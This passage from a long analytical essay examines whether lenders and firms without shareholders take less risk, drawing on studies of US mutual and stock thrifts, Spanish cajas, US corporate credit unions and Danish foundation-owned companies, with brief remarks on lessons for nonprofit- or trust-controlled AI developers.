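If stock thrifts took more risk because the government absorbed part of their losses, they should have become more careful when it stopped doing so, and mutuals should have changed less. Until 1989, the federal insurer of savings and loans handled nearly 70% of failures by putting money into the thrift and keeping it open, and shareholders usually kept some of their stake. In February 1989, President George H. W. Bush announced that the government would close the insurer and replace it with an agency that could only sell or shut down failed thrifts. Rescues fell from 158 in 1988 to three in 1989, and there were none afterward.

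For each type of asset, Sharma measured how its growth as a share of total assets changed at stock thrifts after 1989, then subtracted the corresponding change at mutuals. Stock thrifts moved toward securities, which are relatively safe, and away from riskier loans on apartment buildings. Sharma estimates that if the stock thrifts had responded as little as the mutuals did, they would have made over $2 billion more in risky business and apartment loans and held almost none of their $4.5 billion in securities.

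Whether a mutual was rescued or closed made little difference to the depositors who owned it, since deposit insurance protected them either way. Shareholders stood to lose everything in a closure. But a mutual's managers would lose their jobs in a closure, so one might have expected them to become more careful as well. Sharma argues that mutuals had little risk to cut because they had not been taking excessive risks.

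Contrary to the other results, stock thrifts slightly increased two risky activities, construction lending and direct investment in real estate, relative to mutuals. Sharma points out that such lending was growing across the industry, but comparing stock thrifts with mutuals should already remove an industry-wide trend. Congress also raised capital requirements in August 1989, which probably put the most pressure on thrifts with the least capital. If more of those were stock thrifts, some of the shift may have come from the new requirements rather than the end of rescues.

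When an American property insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays most of its customers' claims and bills the surviving insurers for the cost. Each insurer's share generally depends on how much business it does, not on how risky it is. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty funds and risk-taking*, found that after states passed the laws creating these funds, stock insurers shifted to riskier assets, while mutual insurers showed no significant change.

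Stock insurers became riskier when governments added a guarantee, and stock thrifts became safer when governments weakened one. Mutuals changed little in either case. This is probably the best evidence that shareholders' incentives matter and that mutuals don't simply attract careful people. Careful people could explain why mutuals are always safer, but it is harder to explain that way why the difference in risk between mutual and stock companies grows and shrinks with the guarantee.

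Lamm-Tennant and Starks (1993), in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures*, found that stock insurers' claims varied more relative to premiums than mutuals' claims did. Stock insurers also did more of their business in riskier types of insurance and riskier states. This may be because each form suits different business, rather than because stock ownership encourages risk-taking. Predictable lines of insurance give managers fewer chances to waste money, so customers may be comfortable leaving them to mutuals, which nobody monitors closely. Riskier lines need managers with more discretion and more access to capital, which favours stock companies. If this explanation is right, a stock insurer that became a mutual might not become any safer.

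### The housing bust

The housing bust that began in 2007 let researchers test this again under newer rules. Balla and colleagues studied thrifts that had assets below $10 billion and had existed for at least five years, leaving out those owned by unrelated businesses such as insurers, which might have rescued them. Of the 1,160 thrifts in 2006, 65 had failed by the end of 2013, 17 of them mutuals and 48 stock thrifts. The mutuals studied include the 67 hybrids that had sold a minority stake to investors. The table gives the averages for 2006 and the failure rate afterward.

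| | All mutuals | Hybrids among them | Stock thrifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in 2006 | 743 | 67 | 417 |
| Failed in 2007–13 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Capital, share of assets | 13.0% | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Yearly earnings, share of assets | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Construction and land loans, share of assets | 4.2% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Growth in assets, 2003–06 | 11.8% | 23.8% | 38.6% |

The two forms differed in many ways, and they also operated in places where the bust was more or less severe. To separate these influences, the researchers used a probit model, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It gives each thrift a score and converts the score into a probability:

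*chance of failure = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

Here each *x* is a characteristic of the thrift or its home state, and each *b* is the weight that best fits the actual failures. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The characteristics included the thrift's size, capital, earnings, bad loans and types of lending, and the rise in unemployment and fall in house prices in its home state.

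Being a mutual lowered the score by 0.43, a statistically significant amount. A thrift that was average in every respect had a 2.47% chance of failing. When Balla and colleagues treated every mutual as a stock thrift and left everything else unchanged, that chance rose by 1.91 percentage points according to their text and 2.09 according to their table. The model's weights imply the figure in the table. They also imply that an otherwise average thrift had about a 1.7% chance of failing if it was a mutual and 4.6% if it was a stock company. The raw failure rate of stock thrifts was five times that of mutuals, and the model reduces this to a bit less than three times.

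Construction lending predicted failure, but a large share of home mortgages did not, even though the crisis began in housing. Balla and colleagues infer that small thrifts had mostly avoided the worst mortgages and were hurt by their loans to developers. In 2006, 81 thrifts, 67 of them stock companies, had more than a fifth of their assets in construction and land loans. Twenty of the 81 failed, almost a third of all the failures.

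The result is weaker for the 735 thrifts supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former federal agency, than for those under other agencies. Among these 735, 12.7% of stock companies and 2.9% of mutuals failed, but the difference is not statistically significant once the model accounts for the thrifts' other characteristics. Many of the stock thrifts had made large construction loans, which explains much of the gap.

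The estimated effect of ownership points the same way under the Office of Thrift Supervision and the other supervisors, and the difference between the two estimates is not significant. These results therefore don't show that ownership mattered only under the other supervisors. The group with the significant result also had only 12 failures, compared with 53 under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Dividing the sample leaves too few failures to say much about either group.

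The model takes the loans that a thrift held in 2006 as given, so the researchers also studied how thrifts came to hold them. They started with 1,344 thrifts in 2001, when construction lending was low everywhere, and followed the 1,123 that still existed five years later. They compared thrifts of similar size and capital in states with similar growth in house prices. At mutuals, the share of assets in construction loans rose by 1.8 percentage points less than at stock thrifts, and total assets grew by about 19 percentage points less. Mutuals were also less likely to use brokered deposits, which banks buy through middlemen and often use to grow quickly. They also had higher Z-scores, an estimate of how far earnings would have to fall, relative to their usual variation, to wipe out a bank's capital.

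Such a comparison can mislead if the thrifts that disappeared differed from those that remained. Over the five years, 35% of stock thrifts disappeared, almost all because another bank bought them, compared with only 4% of mutuals. Balla and colleagues estimated each thrift's chance of surviving and adjusted three of their four measures for it. The results for construction lending and growth held up, but mutuals no longer had a significantly better Z-score. The researchers still conclude that mutuals took less risk. The change in the Z-score result matters because the Z-score is the measure closest to insolvency risk, but it relies on earnings during a boom, when risky loans can look very safe.

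Thrifts that had lent heavily to developers later had more trouble with their ordinary home mortgages, so construction lending seems to have been one sign of a broader willingness to take risks. Among thrifts with similar amounts of construction lending, mutuals had fewer bad mortgages than stock thrifts.

### Capital, growth and outside money

Mutuals had more capital than stock thrifts, which would make them safer whatever their managers wanted. Multiplying the average differences in the table by the model's weights gives a rough estimate of how much this contributed. The unexplained effect of being a mutual is 0.43. Lower construction lending adds about 0.20 to the mutuals' advantage and higher capital adds about 0.14, while lower earnings subtract about 0.05. So capital helped, but only about a third as much as the unexplained effect.

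Mutuals hold extra capital largely because they can't sell shares after a loss. That capital counts as part of the effect of ownership if the question is whether mutuals are safer, but not if the question is whether their managers are less tempted to gamble. Mutuals also seem to rely on their reserves more. Among mutual thrifts, those that had set aside more money for bad loans failed less often, but there was no such pattern among stock thrifts.

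Capital doesn't seem to make stock thrifts cautious in the way the theory predicts. New England thrifts that had converted to stock ownership had capital of 10.6% of assets in 1988, compared with 8.7% at mutuals, and still took more risk. Simons suggests that the new money contributed to this, because managers had to find profitable uses for it quickly. Sharma also found that after 1989, stock thrifts with more capital expanded their risky lending faster, while mutuals with more capital expanded it more slowly. The evidence is mixed, though, because the payments by nearly insolvent thrifts in the 1980s do fit the theory.

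The mutuals' slower growth seems to explain little of their safety. When Balla and colleagues added growth over the previous three years to their model, it did not significantly predict failure, and the effect of being a mutual fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.40. The type of growth seems to have mattered more, since thrifts that had recently acquired another bank or expanded into construction lending were more likely to fail.

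Mutuals may have grown slowly because they can't sell shares to raise capital. Without selling shares, a thrift that wants to keep its ratio of capital to assets constant can grow only as fast as its profits add to its capital. The average mutual earned 0.4% of assets in 2006 and had capital equal to 13% of assets, which allows growth of about 3% a year, or almost 10% over three years. The mutuals grew by 12%. The same calculation for stock thrifts gives about 21%, and they grew by 39%. This is rough, since earnings vary from year to year, but it suggests that mutuals were growing about as fast as their profits allowed. A mutual manager who wanted to gamble on rapid growth would have had trouble raising the capital.

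The hybrids help separate the effect of lacking outside money from the effect of lacking controlling shareholders. They could sell shares to investors and pay managers partly in stock, but the parent company that belonged to the depositors kept a majority of the shares. They grew twice as fast as mutuals in general and held slightly more construction loans, yet only one of the 67 failed. About eight would have failed at the stock thrifts' rate, and between one and two at the other mutuals' rate.

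That gives some support to the idea that control matters more than access to capital, but the sample is small and the thrifts chose this structure themselves. The structure also creates conflicts. The depositors' parent company often gives up its share of the dividends, which leaves more for the outside investors. *Mutual Holding Companies* examines how such payments transfer wealth away from depositors. Balla and colleagues add that paying managers in stock could gradually give them the same incentives as managers of an ordinary stock thrift. Some thrifts have also used the hybrid form as a first step toward full conversion.

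## Why did some lenders without shareholders collapse?

Mutual thrifts failed less often than stock thrifts in the American housing bust, but two other groups of lenders without shareholders collapsed in the same crisis. Spain's savings banks, called cajas, had about half of the country's banking market, and most of them had disappeared by the end of 2012. The American corporate credit unions were cooperatives that invested money for other cooperatives. Five of them, which had held three-quarters of the group's assets, failed. Neither group had shareholders who could gain from a gamble, so these failures test the idea that lenders without shareholders are careful.

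### The Spanish cajas

The cajas were founded in the 19th century to offer basic financial services to the poor. They had no legal owners and could not issue ordinary shares (Baudino, Herrera and Restoy, 2023, *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain*). A caja typically spent about a quarter of its profit on social and cultural programmes and kept the rest as capital. Commercial banks could not buy cajas.

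A 1985 law gave depositors between 25% and 50% of the votes in a Spanish caja's governing bodies, employees between 5% and 15%, and local authorities up to 50%. The founders, often civic organizations or public bodies, had the rest. Regional laws then gave seats to regional governments too, which took the politicians' share above half in some places, according to *Governance, human capital and politicisation of Spanish banks* (García-Cestona and Sagarra, 2022). A 2002 law limited public authorities to half of the votes, but politicians got around it by taking seats meant for the other groups. The committee that supervised each caja's board had the same mix of members and just ratified the board's decisions.

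Reforms in 1977 and 1988 let Spain's cajas do the same business as commercial banks and open branches outside their home regions. By 2008 they had almost doubled their branches, to about 25,000. After Spain adopted the euro in 1999, cheap credit fed a property boom, and bank lending to builders and developers grew sixfold between 2000 and 2007. The cajas' lending to property companies grew by an average of 31% a year, only slightly faster than the rate of just under 28% at commercial banks, which had shareholders. But Baudino and colleagues say that more of the cajas' money went to poor projects.

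The cajas had no shares to sell, but this did not hold them back in the way it seems to have held back American mutual thrifts. They sold mortgage-backed bonds to investors, many of them abroad. At the end of 2006 the cajas had €135 billion of these securities outstanding, compared with €82 billion for commercial banks. The bonds gave the cajas more money to lend but no more capital to absorb losses, and the lenders kept the risk on nearly all the mortgages. Martin-Oliver, Ruano and Salas-Fumás (2017), in *The fall of Spanish cajas*, found that the cajas had followed shareholder-owned banks into this kind of funding but lost much more in the crisis.

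When the boom ended, the government first tried to merge weak cajas with stronger ones. It set up a rescue fund in 2009, and Funcas' *Savings Banks* counts 12 consolidations after the fund received its capital in mid-2010, nine of which applied for its money. A 2010 law had the cajas move their banking business into new companies whose shares outsiders could buy. In 2012 Bankia, a bank formed from several cajas, collapsed, and Spain asked its European partners for help. The rescue moved bad property loans into a separate company and imposed losses on holders of the banks' riskier debt, most of whom were ordinary savers.

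Of the 45 cajas, 43 went through a merger or restructuring, and only the two smallest kept their independence and legal form. By the end of 2022, the crisis had directly cost almost €81 billion. The state had paid €57.8 billion of that, and the banking industry the rest. Baudino and colleagues calculate that the four worst-hit banks would have needed almost four times the required capital to cover their losses without public money.

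### Politicians or unqualified chairmen?

Santos (2017) argues in *El Diluvio* that the cajas' governance left them open to capture by regional elites. Politicians had no claim on the cajas' profits, but they could gain from loans to local projects, whether or not the projects made money.

However, politics does not explain very well which cajas did badly. *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) compared cajas in mid-2009, when the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay ranged from 1.75% to more than 7%. Neither the number of board seats that governments filled nor the number of board members who were actually politicians was clearly related to bad loans. The three cajas in the Basque Country had some of the most political boards in Spain but lent cautiously. One of them, BBK, ranked first for politicians on its board and last for property lending.

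There were two exceptions. Cajas whose founders held more board seats had fewer bad loans. Outside the Basque Country, cajas with more politicians on their boards had more bad loans, though this estimate is imprecise.

The chairman's background mattered more. Cuñat and Garicano averaged the characteristics of everyone who had chaired each caja since 2001, weighted by their time in office, and adjusted for the caja's size. About 4% of the average caja's loans were bad. The share was about 1 percentage point lower if the chairman had postgraduate education, 1.2 points lower if they had worked in banking, and 0.8 points higher if they had held elected office. A caja chaired by a former politician with neither qualification would therefore be expected to have about 7% bad loans.

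Two cajas in Andalusia, Unicaja and CajaSur, illustrate the pattern. An economist with a doctorate had run Unicaja since 1991, and 2.9% of its loans were bad. CajaSur's last three chairmen were Catholic priests who had studied theology, and 7.8% of its loans were bad. The state later had to cover some of CajaSur's losses.

If the worst cajas had been gambling, they should have earned more than the others during the boom. But cajas with better-educated and more experienced chairmen were already earning more in 2006, which looks more like better judgement than less risk shifting. Cajas run by former politicians do fit the gambling pattern, since they earned more before the crisis and had more bad loans afterward.

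The results rest on fewer than 40 cajas and can't show that a chairman's background caused the losses. Cuñat and Garicano also left out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, where 17.3% of loans were bad, because the Bank of Spain had taken it over and probably counted bad loans more strictly. Including it makes the effect of education statistically insignificant and makes politicians who held seats meant for other groups look much more harmful. Even if the effects are real, ideal chairmen everywhere would have prevented only about €10 billion of losses by the researchers' estimate, an eighth of the eventual cost. But their data stop in mid-2009, before many of the losses had appeared.

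All these lenders were cajas, so comparing them with one another can't show whether lenders with shareholders would have done better. García-Cestona and Sagarra compared 42 cajas with 16 commercial banks from 2004 to 2009 on four measures of risk: swings in profits, the share of bad loans, and two versions of the Z-score that Balla and colleagues used for thrifts. Before the crisis, the commercial banks were riskier on both Z-scores, as the theory of risk shifting predicts. In 2008 and 2009, risk rose less at the commercial banks than at the cajas on all four measures, and García-Cestona and Sagarra conclude that the commercial banks managed their risks better.

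These two findings partly cancel out. The commercial banks' share of bad loans was about 1.2 percentage points lower than the cajas' in the crisis, after adding the gap before the crisis to the change during it. But their profits swung about as much as the cajas' did, and they still looked slightly riskier on one of the Z-scores. Their clearest advantage was therefore in loan quality. This may be partly because the large commercial banks had expanded in Latin America and Europe, while the cajas concentrated on Spain.

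Competence is also partly related to ownership. García-Cestona and Sagarra found that 40% of the commercial banks' chairmen had previously worked at another bank, compared with 7.5% at the cajas. Almost half of the caja chairmen had been political appointees, compared with 15% at the commercial banks. Shareholders with money at stake have a reason to want a banker in charge, whereas a lender without shareholders can end up with a retired politician in the job.

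The two studies disagree about which qualifications help. García-Cestona and Sagarra found that a chairman's earlier work at other banks had little effect and, unlike Cuñat and Garicano, that a political past had almost none. Banks took less risk when the chairman had spent more years at the same bank, and an ordinary economics degree made no difference. Chairmen with a doctorate or a prestigious MBA did better in the crisis on two of the four measures, but there were signs that they took more risk before it. According to LSE's *Addressing a significant 'hidden' factor behind Spain's failed banks*, Cuñat and Garicano's study influenced Spanish rules of 2010 and 2013 that required caja managers to have suitable education and experience, though hardly any cajas remained by 2013.

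### The American corporate credit unions

A credit union is a cooperative that takes deposits from its members and lends to them. At the end of 2007, the United States had 8,101 credit unions. They could keep their spare cash in 27 corporate credit unions, or "corporates", which were cooperatives that the credit unions owned. U.S. Central did the same job for the corporates. None of these institutions had outside shareholders.

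Few ordinary credit unions failed in the crisis. GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 85 failures between the start of 2008 and mid-2011, or about 1% of all credit unions. It attributes most of them to poor management, and fraud or alleged fraud played a part in 29. But five of the 28 corporates failed over the same period, including U.S. Central and California's WesCorp, the second-largest corporate.

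The failed corporate credit unions had bought large amounts of private-label mortgage securities, bonds that pay investors from a pool of home loans and have no government-backed guarantee. At the end of 2007, these made up 74% of WesCorp's portfolio and 49% of U.S. Central's. Only ten of the 23 surviving corporates held any, and they made up between 1% and 19% of those ten portfolios. Some of the losses also passed from one corporate to another. One failed corporate had more than 40% of its assets in U.S. Central, and two others had about 30% each.

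All the corporates had the same legal form and regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), so neither can explain why some bought so much more than others. GAO attributes the difference to business strategy. The five that failed had tried to attract and keep members by paying more on deposits and charging less for services, so they had to earn more on their investments.

WesCorp's members pressed it for better rates. In National Mortgage News' *The Life & Death of WesCorp*, its former spokesman recalls credit unions phoning WesCorp for its rates, then phoning rival corporate credit unions, then calling WesCorp back to report a better offer. The regulator had let corporates compete nationally after one of them failed in 1995. WesCorp's assets grew from $18 billion in 2002 to about $32 billion in 2007. HousingWire's *NCUA claims WesCorp's demise tied to MBS investments* describes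 the regulator's later lawsuit, which alleged that WesCorp's borrowing had grown more than twentyfold over five years, to over $10 billion.

The regulator's inspector general, William DeSarno, also blamed the pursuit of returns for members. "It was just incredible; they just kept on seeking higher returns," DeSarno said in American Banker's *Final WesCorp Losses Released*. The managers may also have had a personal financial incentive. The head of a credit union that sued them said their bonuses grew as WesCorp did.

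Fama and Jensen treat customers' right to withdraw their money as a check on the managers of a mutual. At WesCorp, the threat of withdrawal pushed managers to take more risk, because members compared interest rates and paid little attention to how WesCorp earned the money to pay them. Any member could attend the meetings that reviewed WesCorp's investments, but fewer and fewer did. Members shared in the gains from risky investments through higher interest, much as shareholders would have. They also had capital at stake, and the credit union whose head complained about bonuses lost $1 million of it. But some of the losses fell on credit unions that had never dealt with WesCorp, because the whole industry had to help cover them.

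In 2010 the inspector general estimated the WesCorp loss at about $5.59 billion, according to Credit Union Times' *WesCorp Execs, NCUA Blamed for Debacle* (2010). By the end of 2012 the estimate was $5.73 billion. According to Credit Union Times' *WesCorp Losses Far Outpace Other Corporates* (2013), this was 84% of the expected losses on the five corporates' securities, although WesCorp had contributed only 39% of those securities. The five failures will ultimately cost less than early estimates suggested. By the end of 2025, NCUA had recovered $3.8 billion through legal claims, after expenses. By 2023, members who had lost capital in the failed corporates had received $2.8 billion, according to CUInsight's *NCUA to distribute $76 million under Corporate System Resolution Program*.

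### Ratings and supervisors

WesCorp had qualified people. Its chief investment officer had 25 years of experience in investment banking, and its chief economist, Dwight Johnston, expected house prices to fall and sold his own home in 2004. His warnings went to the board, but colleagues treated them as a joke, and people at the meeting laughed when he suggested buying government bonds instead. Professional background seemed to protect some cajas, but it did not protect WesCorp, whose experts had become confident after years of good results.

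Part of that confidence came from credit ratings. More than a third of WesCorp's securities were subordinate, meaning they took losses before other securities backed by the same loans, but rating agencies had still given them AAA, the highest grade, or its equivalent. The inspector general classified 166 of the 176 WesCorp mortgage securities it examined as backed by subprime loans or by "Alt-A" loans, which are a grade above subprime. WesCorp included a fall in house prices in its risk models, but never a serious chance that the securities would repay less than it had paid for them.

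By April 2009, the rating agency Moody's expected the subordinate securities to lose 20% to 30% of their original value, according to Credit Union Times (2009). WesCorp held more than $7.5 billion of them, so it could expect to lose at least $1.5 billion. The rules required corporate credit unions to hold capital of only 4% of assets, or about $1.3 billion for WesCorp. A lender without shareholders doesn't automatically have the large capital cushion that helped protect mutual thrifts.

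The regulator had examiners at WesCorp's offices for about 15 years. They noticed the growing concentration in private mortgage securities in 2003 but made no formal finding about it until February 2008. They described the portfolio as well diversified, although many of the loans were in California. National Mortgage News' *IG Report* adds that one lender, Countrywide, had made a large share of the loans. The rules set no specific limit on such concentrations, so the examiners thought they had little power to object. American Banker's *Inside The Failure Of WesCorp* reports that on March 3, 2009, the chief executive was still telling the board that WesCorp might lose nothing. The regulator took control of WesCorp 17 days later.

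Spanish supervisors were slow too. Elcano Royal Institute's *Spanish Financial Crisis* (2021) lists the Bank of Spain's passivity among the causes of the crisis. The central bank had made lenders build up extra reserves in good years, and Santos (2014) argues that too much faith in such safeguards made people complacent. The reserves covered only about 15% of the support that weak banks eventually needed. Regional governments, which appointed many of the cajas' board members, also helped regulate the cajas and had to approve mergers across regional borders.

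Slow supervision and misleading ratings explain why nobody stopped these lenders, but not why they took more risk than others, because the Bank of Spain also supervised the commercial banks and the corporates that survived could have bought the same AAA securities. The corporates that failed differed from the survivors in chasing returns to attract members. No single cause separates the good cajas from the bad ones as clearly, although their chairmen's qualifications explain some of the difference. Antoni Serra-Ramoneda, the former chairman of one large caja, wrote that most managers had welcomed expansion because it brought them power, status and income, while some cajas stayed in their home regions.

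An AI developer without shareholders could also face pressure from customers, have directors without the right expertise, trust outside safety tests as WesCorp trusted credit ratings, and have supervisors who act too late. Political control is less likely to be a problem unless a government gains the power to appoint the developer's directors.

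## Do companies owned by foundations take less risk?

Unlike a Spanish caja, which had no shareholder above its board, a foundation-owned firm has a controlling shareholder, the foundation. This is the closest established model for an AI developer that answers to a nonprofit, like OpenAI, or to a trust that appoints directors, like Anthropic. Denmark is the best place to study these firms because they are common there. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, estimates that they provide 5% of Danish jobs, carry out half of the country's research and development, and make up 70% of the value of its stock market.

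### How a foundation controls a company

Most of these foundations begin with a founder who wants the company to outlast them. The founder gives shares to a new foundation and can't take them back. The foundation's purpose, set out in its charter, is usually to preserve and develop the company and to give some of the dividends to causes such as research or the arts. The foundation's board normally chooses its own new members. Members receive a flat fee and are probably not working toward their next job. In Denmark their average age is 64, ten years older than directors at investor-owned companies, according to *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Thomsen and Hansmann, 2013).

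A government agency, the Foundation Authority, supervises Danish foundations. It approves changes to the charter, can demand any information, and can replace a board that breaks the rules. But it only enforces the law and the charter. It has no say in how the company does business, except in extraordinary decisions that could endanger the foundation's purpose.

The brewer Carlsberg shows how little of a company a foundation needs to own. At the end of 2022, the Carlsberg Foundation held 29% of the capital and 76% of the votes, according to Buchanan and Kaya (2024), in *Foundation Ownership and Creditor Governance*. Other investors would bear most of any loss, but they could not outvote the foundation. (Carlsberg departs from the usual pattern in one respect, because the Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the foundation's board.)

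The foundation elects the company's directors, and its board typically wants to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive. In some firms the same people sit on both boards, and in others the boards are entirely separate. Thomsen and Hansmann argue that separation helps because foundation directors at some distance from the company come to act as if they owned it. They report that companies at a greater distance from their foundations are more profitable.

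The evidence mostly suggests that foundation-owned companies are not badly run, although theories of weak monitoring predict that they would be. Thomsen writes that, in theory, foundation ownership should be "a recipe for disaster". However, Thomsen co-wrote much of this research, and foundations, including those that control Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, helped to pay for some of it.

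### Debt, growth and survival

*Industrial Foundations as Long-term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned firms relied less on debt, with equity financing 11 percentage points more of their assets than at other firms, after adjusting for size, profitability and industry.

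Managers at foundation-owned firms also left less often, after adjusting for the number of managers at each firm. After a year of losses, though, they were about as likely to leave as managers elsewhere. Foundation-owned firms lost more managers after a bad year than family firms did. So foundations seem to respond to failure, contrary to the idea that nobody monitors their managers.

About 30% of foundation-owned firms survive beyond the age of 40, compared with 10% of other firms. Part of this gap arises because founders often set up the foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so companies that close early never have the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared firms that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison still somewhat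 favors foundation-owned firms, because a company that was donated to a foundation 50 years after it started can't have closed at 40.

The researchers also counted mergers, like bankruptcies, as the end of a firm. A foundation required by its charter to keep its company will rarely sell it, so the company will be counted as surviving longer even if it is no less likely to go bankrupt. The same problem came up with the American stock thrifts that other banks bought.

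Thomsen and Hansmann compared each foundation-owned firm with the Nordic firm closest to it in size in the same industry. Listed foundation-owned firms earned more than their matches, but the foundation-owned group earned less when the researchers included unlisted firms. Profits varied less at foundation-owned firms in every comparison. Their sales also grew more slowly, although that difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for size, debt, year and industry. Some matches were poor. Carlsberg's was a much smaller Finnish brewery, and Novo Nordisk had no convincing match.

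*Foundation ownership and firm growth* (Block and Fathollahi, 2022) provides better evidence on growth, from 204 matched pairs of firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland from 2010 to 2019. Sales grew 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly at the foundation-owned firms. The gap was 4 points near the top of the range of growth rates and 1 point in the middle, with no significant difference at the bottom, so foundation-owned firms mainly had fewer years of very fast growth. If these firms were simply steadier, their worst years should also have been milder, which the study does not clearly show.

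| Simple averages | Foundation-owned | Comparison firms | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, share of assets (Denmark) | 52% | 42% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Spread of yearly return on assets, in percentage points (listed Nordic firms) | 9.1 | 11.5 | Thomsen and Hansmann |
| Debt, share of assets (Germany, Austria, Switzerland) | 53% | 64% | Block and Fathollahi |
| Yearly sales growth (Germany, Austria, Switzerland) | 3.9% | 7.2% | Block and Fathollahi |
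| Estimated chance of default (listed firms, many countries) | 1.1% | 1.7% | Buchanan and Kaya |

Growing more slowly does not seem to make foundation-owned firms less profitable. Schröder and Thomsen studied 296 listed firms from 2001 to 2020 and found that the foundation-owned ones did at least as well as similar firms owned by families or investors. Investors also reacted better to acquisitions by foundation-owned firms, which is evidence against the worry that managers without profit-seeking owners will buy other companies just to run something bigger.

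### What lenders think of them

If foundations are less tempted to gamble at their creditors' expense, lenders should notice, since they lose money when they misjudge a borrower. Buchanan and Kaya tested this with 411 listed companies. The largest shareholder was a foundation in 137 of them, and families or institutional investors controlled the rest.

The foundation-owned companies scored better on all four of the study's measures of credit risk, but much of the difference reflects their lower debt, higher profits and steadier share prices. After the researchers controlled for these, the estimated chance of default was still significantly lower. The advantage in Standard & Poor's credit ratings fell from 1.6 grades to 0.6 and was only marginally significant, partly because the agency had rated just 26 of the foundation-owned companies. A bankruptcy score built from accounting figures no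 longer differed significantly. As with the mutual thrifts, these controls may remove part of the effect of ownership, because a cautious owner may be the reason debt is low.

Bank loans are a more direct test of risk shifting, because wary lenders can demand collateral or write restrictions, called covenants, into the contract. In a typical year, 9% of the foundation-owned borrowers had a loan backed by collateral, compared with 19% of the others. Foundation-owned companies had an average of 0.2 covenants, compared with 1.4 at the other companies, and their loans ran about seven months longer. Foundation-owned companies did not pay significantly less interest, but interest rates were available for fewer than 100 companies.

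Geography could explain some of this, because Buchanan and Kaya matched companies by size and industry but not by country. Only 4 of the 137 foundation-owned companies were North American, compared with 77 of the 274 others, and banks in different countries write different contracts. The results for covenants and loan length held up when the researchers added measures of each country's financial development, but those measures can't capture every difference between American and Danish loans.

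### Is the foundation the cause?

Founders tend to give away companies that are already doing well. A business close to failure is worth little as a gift, and one that needs a lot of outside capital is a poor fit for an owner who doesn't want to give up control. Low debt and steady profits may therefore be reasons a company ended up with a foundation rather than results of foundation ownership.

Thomsen and Hansmann reasoned that if foundations simply inherit good companies, the advantage should fade with time. They found no such decline. However, Thomsen's review describes an earlier study, from 1999, in which the relative performance of foundation-owned firms worsened as they aged.

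Foundations may also be cautious because, like families, they hold a large stake in one company and intend to keep it. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies differed less from family firms than from all other firms. The gap in equity was 6 points rather than 11, the gap in managers leaving was less than half as large, and the difference in closures and mergers was no longer significant. Families can keep the profits, so the lack of a personal claim on profit can't explain the caution they share with foundations. An investor with shares in 500 companies loses little if one of them fails, but a foundation that owns a single company would lose nearly everything if it failed.

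A law split each of a group of Danish savings banks into a bank with shares and a foundation that held a controlling stake, a rare case in which a founder did not choose foundation ownership. According to Thomsen and Hansmann, some of these banks took excessive risks and failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and critics partly blamed a lack of active ownership. This is only anecdotal evidence, because there is no comparison with other Danish banks. Still, it resembles what happened to the cajas, and the main studies (Thomsen and colleagues, Thomsen and Hansmann, Block and Fathollahi, and Schröder and Thomsen) would have missed it because they all left out banks. So the research on foundations lacks data on the industry that is most informative about mutuals.

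### Does this protect outsiders?

Low debt, steady profits and long survival all concern risk to the organization itself. They would help outsiders after a moderate accident, but the extra equity makes almost no difference to victims of a much larger one. Suppose two companies each have assets of $100 million, and one has debts of $48 million and the other $58 million, roughly the Danish averages. If an accident does $50 million of damage, only the first company can pay for all of it. If the accident does $500 million of damage, and the victims share what is left with the lenders in proportion to their claims, they get about $91 million from the first company and $90 million from the second.

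The most relevant evidence on outsiders comes from Schröder and Thomsen's other study, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), which compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industries from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher ratings for environmental and social performance. They kept up this work during the financial crisis, when cutting it would have saved money, and committed to larger emissions cuts after the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

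This suggests that their controllers care somewhat about people outside the company. But a rating is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A company can publish good policies and still run a plant that has a small chance of poisoning a town, and it can commit to cutting emissions without having cut them. Counts of toxic releases, like those that Akey and Appel used, would be more convincing.

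The purpose of these foundations also limits what we can learn from them. Their charters mostly direct them to look after a company, so it isn't surprising that they do. A nonprofit that controls an AI developer may instead have a mission to protect the public. It might be more willing to sacrifice the company to protect outsiders, but studies of foundation-owned brewers and drugmakers can't show whether it would.

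### When the foundation overrules the company

A foundation can restrain a company only if it is willing to use its votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes in 2025, though not to slow the company down. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had slumped. When the chief executive stepped down earlier that year, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run Novo Nordisk, joined its board as an observer.

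In October the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how fast to replace directors. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* reports that the foundation wanted sweeping changes and a faster restructuring. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its chair, Helge Lund, its vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for election at a special meeting in November. They made up seven of the board's twelve members. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed Sørensen as the new chair. The foundation controls most of the votes, so the departing directors had no realistic way to resist.

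The foundation used its power readily, which many critics of foundation ownership would not have expected, but it did so because the company was losing to a competitor. Although nobody on its board could pocket the profits, the foundation reacted to a falling share price much as an impatient investor might have. It pushed for a faster restructuring, and there is no sign that it asked the company to take risks with patients. However, its choice of chair put one person at the head of both boards, which reduces the distance between them that Thomsen and Hansmann credit for the success of such companies.

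## Do patients fare better in hospitals without shareholders?

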